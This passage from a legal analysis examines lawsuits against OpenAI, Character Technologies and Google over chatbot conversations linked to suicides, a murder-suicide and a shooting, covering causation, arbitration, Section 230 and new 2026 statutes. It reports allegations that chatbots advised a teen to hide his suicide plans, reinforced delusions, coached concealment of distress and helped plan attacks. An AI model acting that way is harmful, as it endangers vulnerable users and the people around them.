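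Tech Justice Law Project's *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026) adds a count for negligent undertaking, under which someone who takes on protecting another person must do so with reasonable care. This gives a plaintiff another way to avoid *Nally* if OpenAI's promises about crisis safeguards amount to taking on that protection.

### Negligence per se and the crime of aiding suicide

Section 401(a) of California's Penal Code makes it a felony to deliberately aid, advise or encourage someone to commit suicide. The Raines have no separate count for negligence per se and instead list this crime among the unlawful practices under California's Unfair Competition Law. If they could use it in their negligence claims, they would gain a considerable advantage, because in California violating a protective statute creates a presumption of negligence that the defendant can try to rebut.

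A statute against encouraging suicide is clearly meant to protect people like Adam, but proving that OpenAI broke it is much harder. In the Ozzy Osbourne case, the California Court of Appeal required direct participation and a specific intent that the person die. ChatGPT's replies to Adam come closer to direct participation than songs sold to the public, but software has no intent in the legal sense. The Raines would probably have to show that people at OpenAI wanted a user to die, but they allege a different state of mind in their complaint, that the company put growth ahead of safety.

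Licensing laws avoid this problem because they do not require intent to cause death. The *Lines* complaint includes a separate negligence count under the state's business code, which could in principle lead to damages and not just a refund.

### OpenAI's answer to the Raines

OpenAI filed its answer on November 25, 2025. It said in *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025) that the original complaint quoted selected parts of Adam's chats that needed more context. It had given the court the transcripts under seal, and in December it said that the family wanted to keep only some of them sealed.

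One of OpenAI's defenses is misuse. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Court Filing Cites Adam Raine’s ChatGPT Rule Violations as Potential Cause* reports that the company listed unauthorized, unintended and unforeseeable use among the possible causes of Raine's death. His family had already alleged that he used ChatGPT in a foreseeable way. They have the stronger position, because OpenAI wrote detailed rules for conversations about suicide and must have expected such conversations. Under California law, misuse is a full defense to a product claim only if it was unforeseeable, although a user's own carelessness can reduce the damages.

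OpenAI also relied on its terms of use. In them, it prohibited users from asking for advice about self-harm and told them not to treat output as their only source of truth, according to an article republished by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. The terms also required users under 18 to have a parent's consent. Jay Edelson, the family's lawyer, replied that OpenAI was blaming Adam for using ChatGPT "in the very way it was programmed to act", Carrier Management (2025) reported. A rule against a dangerous use is weak evidence that the use was unforeseeable, since companies write such rules for things they expect people to do.

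OpenAI's strongest factual point is that ChatGPT directed Adam to seek help more than 100 times, as reported in Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025). The Raines argue that these referrals gave a false impression of safety while the chatbot continued the conversation. The referrals could persuade jurors that OpenAI took precautions, but they also suggest that ChatGPT's software repeatedly recognized signs of a crisis, which supports the family's argument that it should have done more.

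Finally, OpenAI said Adam had told ChatGPT that he had recurring suicidal thoughts in the years before he used it and had repeatedly reached out to people he trusted, according to MLex's *OpenAI answers US chatbot safety complaint from family of Adam Raine* (2025). The family does not dispute the earlier thoughts, and its complaint quotes Adam saying they began when he was about 11. It argues that OpenAI could foresee that vulnerable teenagers would use ChatGPT and that the design made them less safe. A person's existing illness does not excuse a defendant who makes it worse, but it makes the defendant's contribution harder to measure.

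### Suicide as a superseding cause

The Raines must prove that ChatGPT was a substantial factor in Adam's death, but it need not have been the only cause. OpenAI can argue that his suicide was a superseding cause. California's rule comes largely from the Court of Appeal's decision in *Tate v. Canonica* (1960). Under that decision, a careless defendant is liable if its conduct caused a mental illness that produced an uncontrollable impulse to die, but not if the person understood the act and could have chosen otherwise. A defendant who intended to cause serious distress can be liable even without such an impulse if the distress was a substantial factor in the suicide.

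The exception for an uncontrollable impulse fits Adam's case poorly because the long record of planning, though damaging to OpenAI, also suggests that he acted deliberately. In *Corales v. Bennett* (2009), the Ninth Circuit applied California law to the suicide of a 14-year-old whom a vice principal had threatened with discipline. It ruled for the school officials because the evidence did not show an uncontrollable impulse.

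The Raines have a better argument based on foreseeability. A later act usually does not break the causal link if the risk of that act is what made the defendant's conduct careless. If OpenAI should have built stronger safeguards because some users might take their own lives, then suicide is the harm those safeguards were meant to prevent. But courts have often treated suicide as an exception, so the family may still lose on this point.

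The chat logs are the most direct evidence of causation. They can show whether Adam's plans changed after particular replies, whether he acted on information from ChatGPT, and whether its replies discouraged him from seeking help. The alleged advice to keep his plans from his family matters especially because Adam had written that he wanted someone to find out and stop him, which suggests that a different response could have changed what happened.

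The usage figures are weaker evidence on their own. The complaint says Adam mentioned suicide 213 times and ChatGPT 1,275 times, and that he was spending almost four hours a day on it by March 2025. Heavy use could have deepened his depression, or worsening depression could have led him to use the chatbot more. Medical records, testimony from friends and family, and a psychiatrist's reconstruction of his last months could help distinguish these explanations. OpenAI's internal data could show whether suicidal users are more likely to get help when ChatGPT redirects them or ends the chat.

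The complaint also quotes Altman's estimate that about 1,500 people a week talk to ChatGPT about suicide and then kill themselves. The estimate supports the claim that OpenAI could foresee such deaths, but it is not evidence that ChatGPT caused them, because a service with hundreds of millions of users will have many who are suicidal for other reasons.

### When terms of service bind a family

Many companies' terms of service require users to take disputes to a private arbitrator instead of a court, and some also cap the company's liability. Character Technologies tried to use such terms against a Texas family. The mother, who appeared as Jane Doe, told a Senate subcommittee in September 2025 that the company had forced her into arbitration because her son had accepted its terms at 15. She said the terms capped its liability at $100 and that the company then refused to take part in the arbitration.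 Character Technologies denied offering her $100.

A minor can usually cancel a contract, and California's Family Code extends that right to the heirs of a minor who dies. The Raines could therefore reject the terms that Adam accepted. Courts sometimes refuse to let minors keep a service's benefits while rejecting its conditions. Because the young users in *E.K.D. v. Facebook* (2012) had continued to use the site, a federal judge in Illinois held them to a clause about where they could sue. That reasoning is harder to apply to a user who has died.

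A company may also argue that the arbitrator, not a judge, should decide whether the minor can cancel the agreement. The Sixth Circuit accepted this argument in *In re StockX Customer Data Security Breach Litigation* (2021), where the terms gave such questions to the arbitrator. A family could then have to go to arbitration first to argue that the case belongs in court.

If the user was an adult, whether the family must arbitrate depends on which claim it brings. A survival action belongs to the dead person, so a valid arbitration agreement that person made generally covers it. A wrongful death action in California belongs to the relatives, who usually have not agreed to arbitrate. In *Avila v. Southern California Specialty Care* (2018), the Court of Appeal kept a son's wrongful death claim in court even though he had signed an arbitration agreement on his father's behalf. The main exception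 covers medical malpractice by licensed providers, so it would not help a company accused of practicing without a license. A family bringing both claims could therefore have to pursue two proceedings over the same death.

Liability caps are less of an obstacle in these cases. California does not enforce contract terms that excuse a company from fraud or willful injury. Its Supreme Court held in *Vandermark v. Ford Motor Co.* (1964) that a seller's contractual limits do not defeat a strict liability claim for personal injury. A cap is therefore most likely to matter in an ordinary negligence claim by an adult, though a court may still refuse to enforce it if the service is important to the public.

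### The coordinated state cases and the federal murder-suicide case

Seven more suits followed in November 2025, four from families of people who had died and three from survivors. According to Fortune (2025), the plaintiffs alleged that ChatGPT had caused suicides and harmful delusions even in people with no earlier mental health problems. They asked California's courts to handle their cases together with *Raine*, because all eight concerned the same product and would probably face the same defenses.

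On February 3, 2026, Judge Stephen Murphy of the Superior Court of California granted the request to coordinate the cases (*Order Re*, 2026). The coordinated proceeding, JCCP 5431, began with 12 cases. OpenAI supported coordination, while Matthew Raine and First County Bank, the plaintiff in another case, opposed it. Murphy recommended San Francisco as the site and paused all the cases, including any further challenges to the complaints, until a coordination judge was assigned. He did not decide whether any of the claims was valid.

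Coordination lets one judge rule on shared questions, such as whether ChatGPT is a product, and avoids inconsistent rulings. It can also delay the cases of families who sued early, such as the Raines. Causation will still differ between cases because each person had a different history and received different messages. OpenAI said the plaintiffs' lawyers had told the court they planned to file more suits. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that by October 2026 the company also faced complaints from eight more state attorneys general.

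One related case remained outside the coordinated proceeding. Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his 83-year-old mother and then himself in Connecticut in August 2025, after ChatGPT allegedly reinforced his delusions about her. First County Bank sued OpenAI in state court on behalf of the mother's estate, and Emily Lyons sued in federal court on behalf of Soelberg's. OpenAI asked the federal court to dismiss or pause Lyons's case under the Colorado River doctrine, which allows a federal court to step aside in exceptional circumstances when a state case is likely to resolve the same dispute.

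Chief Judge Richard Seeborg refused on April 13, 2026. He accepted that the cases shared important facts but doubted that the state case would resolve everything in the federal one, Courthouse News reported. The estates claim different harms. The mother's estate must link ChatGPT to a killing by another person. Soelberg's estate must link it to his suicide and explain why OpenAI should be held responsible for his violence.

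Seeborg ruled only on whether the case should wait and did not assess the claims. As a result, a federal judge may have to apply California product liability law to ChatGPT before the state's appeals courts have done so. The federal judge would be predicting state law, and the judge in the coordinated cases would not have to follow that decision.

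## Section 230, contested motions and new statutes in 2026

Section 230 protects a company only as the publisher of someone else's information, so a family suing over a chatbot's replies can argue that the company helped create them, or that the claim concerns the product's design rather than publishing. The Ninth Circuit developed both arguments in cases about older websites and apps.

### The material contribution test

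Roommates.com matched people renting out rooms with people looking for rooms. It required users to state their sex, sexual orientation and whether they would bring children, and used the answers to decide which listings each person saw. Fair housing groups sued for discrimination. In *Fair Housing Council v. Roommates.com* (2008), the Ninth Circuit held that Section 230 did not protect the required questions or the searches based on the answers, because the company had helped develop that content. The statute did protect an open comment box, even though some users wrote discriminatory preferences in it.

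Under the court's test, a company helps develop content if it "contributes materially to the alleged illegality". In the judges' example, an editor who corrects the spelling in a defamatory message stays immune, but one who removes the word "not" from a harmless message, so that it accuses someone of a crime, loses immunity. *Generative AI and Section 230* (2025), a law review article about startups, pairs this test with the neutral tools test, under which a company stays immune if it merely supplies a tool that users can put to lawful or unlawful use.

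### Claims about design

Snapchat once had a filter that showed a user's speed on a photo or video. In 2017 three young men in Wisconsin died in a high-speed crash shortly after one of them had used it. Two of the families alleged that many users believed Snapchat would reward them for recording a speed above 100 miles an hour, and that Snap had designed the app negligently.

In *Lemmon v. Snap* (2021), the Ninth Circuit held that Section 230 did not bar the parents' claim because they were suing Snap as the maker of a product, and Snap could have removed its speed filter without changing anything users posted. The court added that Section 230 would have barred a claim that blamed Snap for publishing other users' photos of dangerous driving.

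A complaint that a chatbot lacks session limits or alerts for parents resembles *Lemmon*. But a complaint that the chatbot should have refused to discuss suicide depends more on what it said, so the family would probably also have to show that the company helped create those words.

### From a forum post to a chatbot's own words

If someone posts a message encouraging suicide on a forum, Section 230's protection for the company that runs the forum depends on how much the company's software adds to the message.

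| What the user reads | Who created the words | Is the company likely to be immune? |
|---|---|---|
| The forum post | The person who posted it | Yes |
| A search result quoting the post | The same person, though software chose the excerpt | Yes |
| A chatbot's summary of the post | The person supplied the ideas and the model wrote the sentences | Uncertain |
| Encouragement that a chatbot composes | The model, in response to the user | Probably not |

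A search engine usually keeps its immunity when it chooses an excerpt, even if the result is misleading. In *O'Kroley v. Fastcase* (2016), a Google result displayed a man's name beside words about a child sex offense from the listing for a different case. The Sixth Circuit held that Google was not liable for reproducing the text.

Section 230 is harder to apply when a chatbot summarizes a post. Eugene Volokh wrote on The Volokh Conspiracy that a program may be immune if it accurately restates existing material in different words. Under the *Roommates.com* test, a summary that accurately repeated a post's encouragement of suicide might therefore be protected. But if the post had warned against suicide and the chatbot turned the warning into a recommendation, the company would have contributed what made the text harmful.

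When a chatbot composes the encouragement itself, the company has no earlier author to blame. The company could point to the user's prompts, but sharing authorship with the user would not make it immune. Its argument would be stronger if the user had deliberately bypassed the safeguards than if the user had only described feeling hopeless.

Users also write many of the Characters on Character.AI, supplying a name, a greeting and a description of the personality. If the app displays a user's greeting unchanged, the company has a good claim to immunity for it. The company's model writes the later replies, but Character Technologies could still argue that it supplies a neutral tool and that a cruel Character follows its author's instructions. That argument would be weak if a user had written an ordinary romantic Character and the model began to encourage suicide on its own.

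### Arguments for and against immunity

Chris Cox, who wrote Section 230 with Ron Wyden when both were in the House of Representatives, told *The Washington Post* in 2023 that when ChatGPT creates illegal content, "Section 230 will not be a defense" (quoted in Brown, 2026, *This 1996 Law Protects Free Speech Online*). Wyden has also suggested that the law does not cover generative AI, according to Techdirt's *Yes, Section 230 Should Protect ChatGPT And Other Generative AI Tools* (2023). Judges may find these views persuasive, but they interpret the text Congress passed rather than statements its members made decades later.

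The technology policy scholar Matt Perault reached the same conclusion from the statute's text in *Section 230 Won't Protect ChatGPT* (2023). He found it hard to imagine a court holding that a model does not develop, at least "in part", an answer it drafts. A company that used the same model only to rank search results might keep its immunity. Perault also reported that Justice Neil Gorsuch had suggested during a Supreme Court argument that the statute does not protect AI-generated text, but the Court did not rule on the point.

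On the other side, Bambauer and Surdeanu (2023) argued that Section 230 is likely to protect the creators of text-generating AI. The argument works best when a model repackages what other people have written, and is harder to apply to a private conversation in which the model responds to one person's plans and feelings. Jess Miers, who defended immunity in the Techdirt article, has since moved closer to Perault's position. She told Brown that output expresses developers' "own editorial framing", which makes them partial creators, and that generative AI will eventually need its own form of immunity.

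Some defenders of immunity might treat the chatbot itself as the other information content provider. Volokh objected that a person harmed by false output would then have nobody to sue. The statute's definition of a content provider as a "person or entity" also counts against the idea, because a model is legally neither.

Henderson, Hashimoto and Lemley (2023), in *Where's the Liability in Harmful AI Speech?*, argued that whether Section 230 applies depends on how a system works. They separately analyzed basic models, systems that only quote, systems that retrieve documents before answering, and models trained on human feedback. Language models usually predict new text instead of copying a source, so they can produce harmful statements that appear nowhere in their training data. It is therefore hard to describe every output as someone else's information.

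They opposed blanket immunity but warned against broad liability, and urged courts to consider what designs each rule would encourage. For example, if quotations are immune and summaries are not, a company might repeat a dangerous forum post word for word, even though a summary could leave out the harmful part and add a crisis line.

Perault's main concern was that companies facing lawsuits would restrict what their models can do, and that small firms would suffer most. He proposed a narrow immunity that would expire after two years while researchers studied the effects. He now leads AI policy at Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that invests in AI companies. His concern is a reason for Congress to change the law, but it does not show that the present law protects chatbots.

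### Which defendants have raised Section 230

OpenAI listed Section 230 among its defenses in its November 2025 answer to the Raines' complaint. A defendant does not ask a judge to rule on a defense merely by listing it in an answer, and the February 2026 order coordinating the California cases did not address the Section 230 defense. Character Technologies relied on the First Amendment and state law in *Garcia*.

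The most relevant rulings come from suits over fraudulent advertisements on Meta's platforms. In *Bouck v. Meta*, claims survived a motion to dismiss on the theory that Meta's generative AI tools could make it a "creator" of unlawful ads, according to lawyers Baran, Kim and Halberstadter. Munger, Tolles & Olson's *Jonathan Blavin and Andrew Nguyen Author Article on Section 230* (2026) cites *Bouck* and an earlier case, *Forrest v. Meta*, as signs that courts are becoming more reluctant to grant immunity at the motion-to-dismiss stage. Blavin has represented Character Technologies, so this assessment comes from the defense side. The "creator" theory may fit chatbots better than ad tools, because a chatbot may compose harmful encouragement that nobody requested, while an advertiser supplies a product and a purpose for the ad.

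Google lost a motion to dismiss in *Starbuck v. Google* in July 2026. The conservative activist Robby Starbuck alleges that Bard, Google's earlier chatbot, generated false accusations of sexual assault against him. Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck’s AI Defamation Suit* (2026) reports that Judge Meghan Adams of the Delaware Superior Court let his defamation claims proceed under ordinary defamation law and left the new questions about AI for later. The decision does not establish that a chatbot is a product.

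### What the social media cases add

In March 2026 a California jury in *K.G.M. v. Meta* found Meta and YouTube negligent in designing addictive features that harmed a young user. The jury did not consider the plaintiff's product liability claims. SCOCAblog's *The platform is the product* explains that the trial court had dismissed those claims on a demurrer, holding that social media platforms are services because they are intangible. The court also thought people use the platforms in too many different ways for jurors to apply the consumer expectations and risk-utility tests.

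Meta then argued that Section 230 entitled it to a complete victory because the plaintiff was addicted to other people's content, not to the platforms, according to Law360's *Meta Says Section 230 Foils Social Media Addiction Verdict*. The judge let the $6 million verdict stand, Law360's *Meta, YouTube Lose Bid To Void $6M Addiction Verdict* reports. Meta's argument would be harder for a chatbot company to make, because the company's own model generates the messages that allegedly keep people talking.

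A federal court reached the opposite result in *Bogard v. TikTok*, where bereaved parents and a foundation sued TikTok and YouTube over allegedly defective systems for reporting dangerous videos. The companies argued in their *Bogard vs TikTok Motion to Dismiss First Amended Complaint* (2025) that Section 230 barred the strict liability and negligence counts. The court dismissed the case in its *Order Granting Defendants’ Joint Motion to Dismiss Amended Complaint*. A demand for better handling of reports is hard to separate from a demand that the platform remove other users' videos. An endless feed or a stream of notifications, however, can keep someone online whatever the posts contain.

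Judges disagree about whether such features are products. In the main federal litigation over social media addiction, the defendants asked the judge to dismiss the whole complaint under Section 230 and the First Amendment. In an *Order granting and denying in part*, she let some product claims proceed, assessing each feature separately instead of deciding whether a whole platform is a product. In *Neville v. Snap*, a California court called the choice between product and service a "false dichotomy" and refused to dismiss claims over fentanyl sales on Snapchat. These are trial court rulings, so they do not bind the judge in the coordinated ChatGPT cases.

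The highest court in Massachusetts went further in April 2026, when it ruled against Meta. Eric Goldman's blog post *With Opinions Like This, Congress Doesn't Need to Repeal Section 230* (2026) criticized the ruling for severely limiting, and perhaps eliminating, Section 230 in the state.

### Google's motion in Gavalas

Jonathan Gavalas, a 36-year-old from Florida, took his own life after using Google's chatbot, Gemini. His father, Joel, sued Google in federal court in Northern California on March 4, 2026, according to AI Law Wiki's *Gavalas v Google LLC*. He alleges that Gemini drew his son into delusions and violent planning.

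Google moved to dismiss on May 15. It argued that a chatbot's "dynamic outputs" are not suitable targets for product liability and that the father had no basis for his UCL claims, according to Mealey's *Product Liability, UCL Claims Unsupported In Chatbot Suit, Google Says* (2026). The first argument resembles the reasoning in *K.G.M.* A design defect is supposed to be present in every unit, but two people can type the same question into Gemini and get different answers.

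That does not settle whether the system producing the answers is defective. SCOCAblog distinguishes a social media feed, which varies by user, from the underlying software, which is the same for everyone. Gavalas could similarly challenge how Gemini handles signs of delusion across a long conversation. He would need evidence of a feasible safer design and of a recurring fault, because one terrible conversation would not show how the system usually behaves. Google's argument is stronger if he asks jurors to condemn particular sentences. The *Garcia* judge drew a similar line between design and expression.

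### OpenAI's motion in the Florida State University suit

A woman named Joshi, whose husband died in the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University, sued OpenAI in federal court in Tallahassee on May 10, 2026. She alleges that ChatGPT reinforced the beliefs of the gunman, Phoenix Ikner, helped him plan the attack and failed to flag his messages for human review. According to News4JAX's *Family sues OpenAI, says ChatGPT helped Florida State shooter plan attack* (2026), her claims include negligence, strict product liability and negligent entrustment, which means supplying something dangerous to a person the supplier should have known would misuse it. She also anticipates a Section 230 defense in her complaint.

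OpenAI asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing that it could not have known what Ikner planned and had no duty to give a warning that might have prevented the shooting, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. In the school shooting case *James*, the Sixth Circuit thought it important that the game and film companies did not know the killer existed. OpenAI's software exchanged messages with Ikner, but a court might not treat the company as knowing what those messages said. The missing flags support Joshi's claim that the design was defective, but they make it harder for her to show that anyone at OpenAI knew of the danger.

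Joshi may have more success with the broad Florida rule on foreseeable risks that the *Garcia* judge applied, though another judge may read it differently. OpenAI could also argue that the gunman's crime was a superseding cause.

OpenAI also raised the First Amendment. Joshi replied that it cannot shield the company's conduct, according to Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*. Tyler Tone, who works for FIRE, sets out the free speech case in *How does the First Amendment govern liability for AI?* (2026). He argues that readers can judge an idea for themselves, whereas buyers cannot inspect a car's accelerator. He compares most chatbot advice to a book or a stranger's remarks, for which courts rarely impose a duty of care. Tone also cites a suit over the Netflix series *13 Reasons Why*, in which a girl's family blamed the recommendation algorithm for her suicide.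 The court rejected the claim because it depended on the show's content.

Tone's own example shows a limit of the comparison with a stranger. In *Yania v. Bigan* (1959), the Pennsylvania Supreme Court refused to hold a man liable for taunting another into a fatal jump, but it assumed that the man who jumped was an adult "in full possession of all his mental faculties". That assumption does not fit a 13-year-old or a delusional man.

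Tone acknowledges that general information differs from informed help with a particular crime, but argues that a developer with a huge number of users has little reason to foresee any one attack, and that failing to prevent harm is not the same as aiding it. The second point is a stronger defense against a claim for aiding and abetting than against one for negligence, which can rest on a failure to take precautions. By early December 2026, the press had reported no ruling on OpenAI's motion or on Google's motion in *Gavalas*.

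### New statutes and bills

California's Companion Chatbot Law, SB 243, took effect on January 1, 2026. It applies to chatbots that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over several conversations, with exceptions for tools such as customer service bots. Operators must maintain a protocol for preventing suicidal content and referring users at risk to crisis services. When they know a user is a minor, they must also disclose that the chatbot is AI, remind the user at least every three hours to take a break, and take steps to prevent sexually explicit images and suggestions.

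A person injured by a violation can sue for a court order and for actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater. Plaintiffs can therefore seek damages without having to show that a chatbot is a product. They must still prove that a violation caused the injury and overcome any defense under the First Amendment or Section 230.

The parents of a 13-year-old girl invoked the statute in *Emma v. Google*, filed in California on November 4, 2026. They allege that Gemini, which appeared unprompted in a search on her school laptop, convinced her that she had severe mental disorders, helped her plan her suicide and coached her to hide her distress. The family's lawyers say in EdTech Law Center's *Emma v. Google* (2026) that her father intervened in time. The parents also claim defective design, failure to warn and negligence. Law360's *Google Sued Over Claims Its School AI Fueled Suicide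 Plot* reports that the case is now in federal court.

Google can argue that Gemini's AI Mode is a search feature, not a companion. The family can answer that the definition concerns what a chatbot can do, and that Emma was exchanging thousands of messages a month with it by March 2026. The school account may help show that Google knew she was a minor. The statute probably does not cover her conversations in December 2025, before it took effect, and it does not help the families in *Garcia* and *Raine*, whose sons died earlier.

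California's AB 316 took effect on the same day. It bars defendants that developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously, so OpenAI cannot defend against a covered claim by saying that ChatGPT acted on its own. The law leaves other defenses in place, including arguments about causation, foreseeability and the fault of other people. OpenAI could therefore still argue that a suicide was a superseding cause.

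Congress could change the effect of both statutes. In March 2026 the White House recommended a federal framework that would override state AI laws it considers cumbersome (Rinkerman 2026, *Allegedly Injurious Chatbot Output In Civil And Criminal Contexts*). Bloomberg Government reported that Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley have proposed the AI LEAD Act, which would apply product liability law to AI systems and let victims sue developers. The bill has not become law. If it did, defendants could no longer defeat a claim under it by arguing that a chatbot is a service, but they could still raise the First Amendment. In 2023 Hawley and Senator Richard Blumenthal proposed excluding generative AI from Section 230, but that bill expired.

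The European Union has already adopted a directive that treats software, including AI, as a product. The directive applies to products placed on the market from December 9, 2026.
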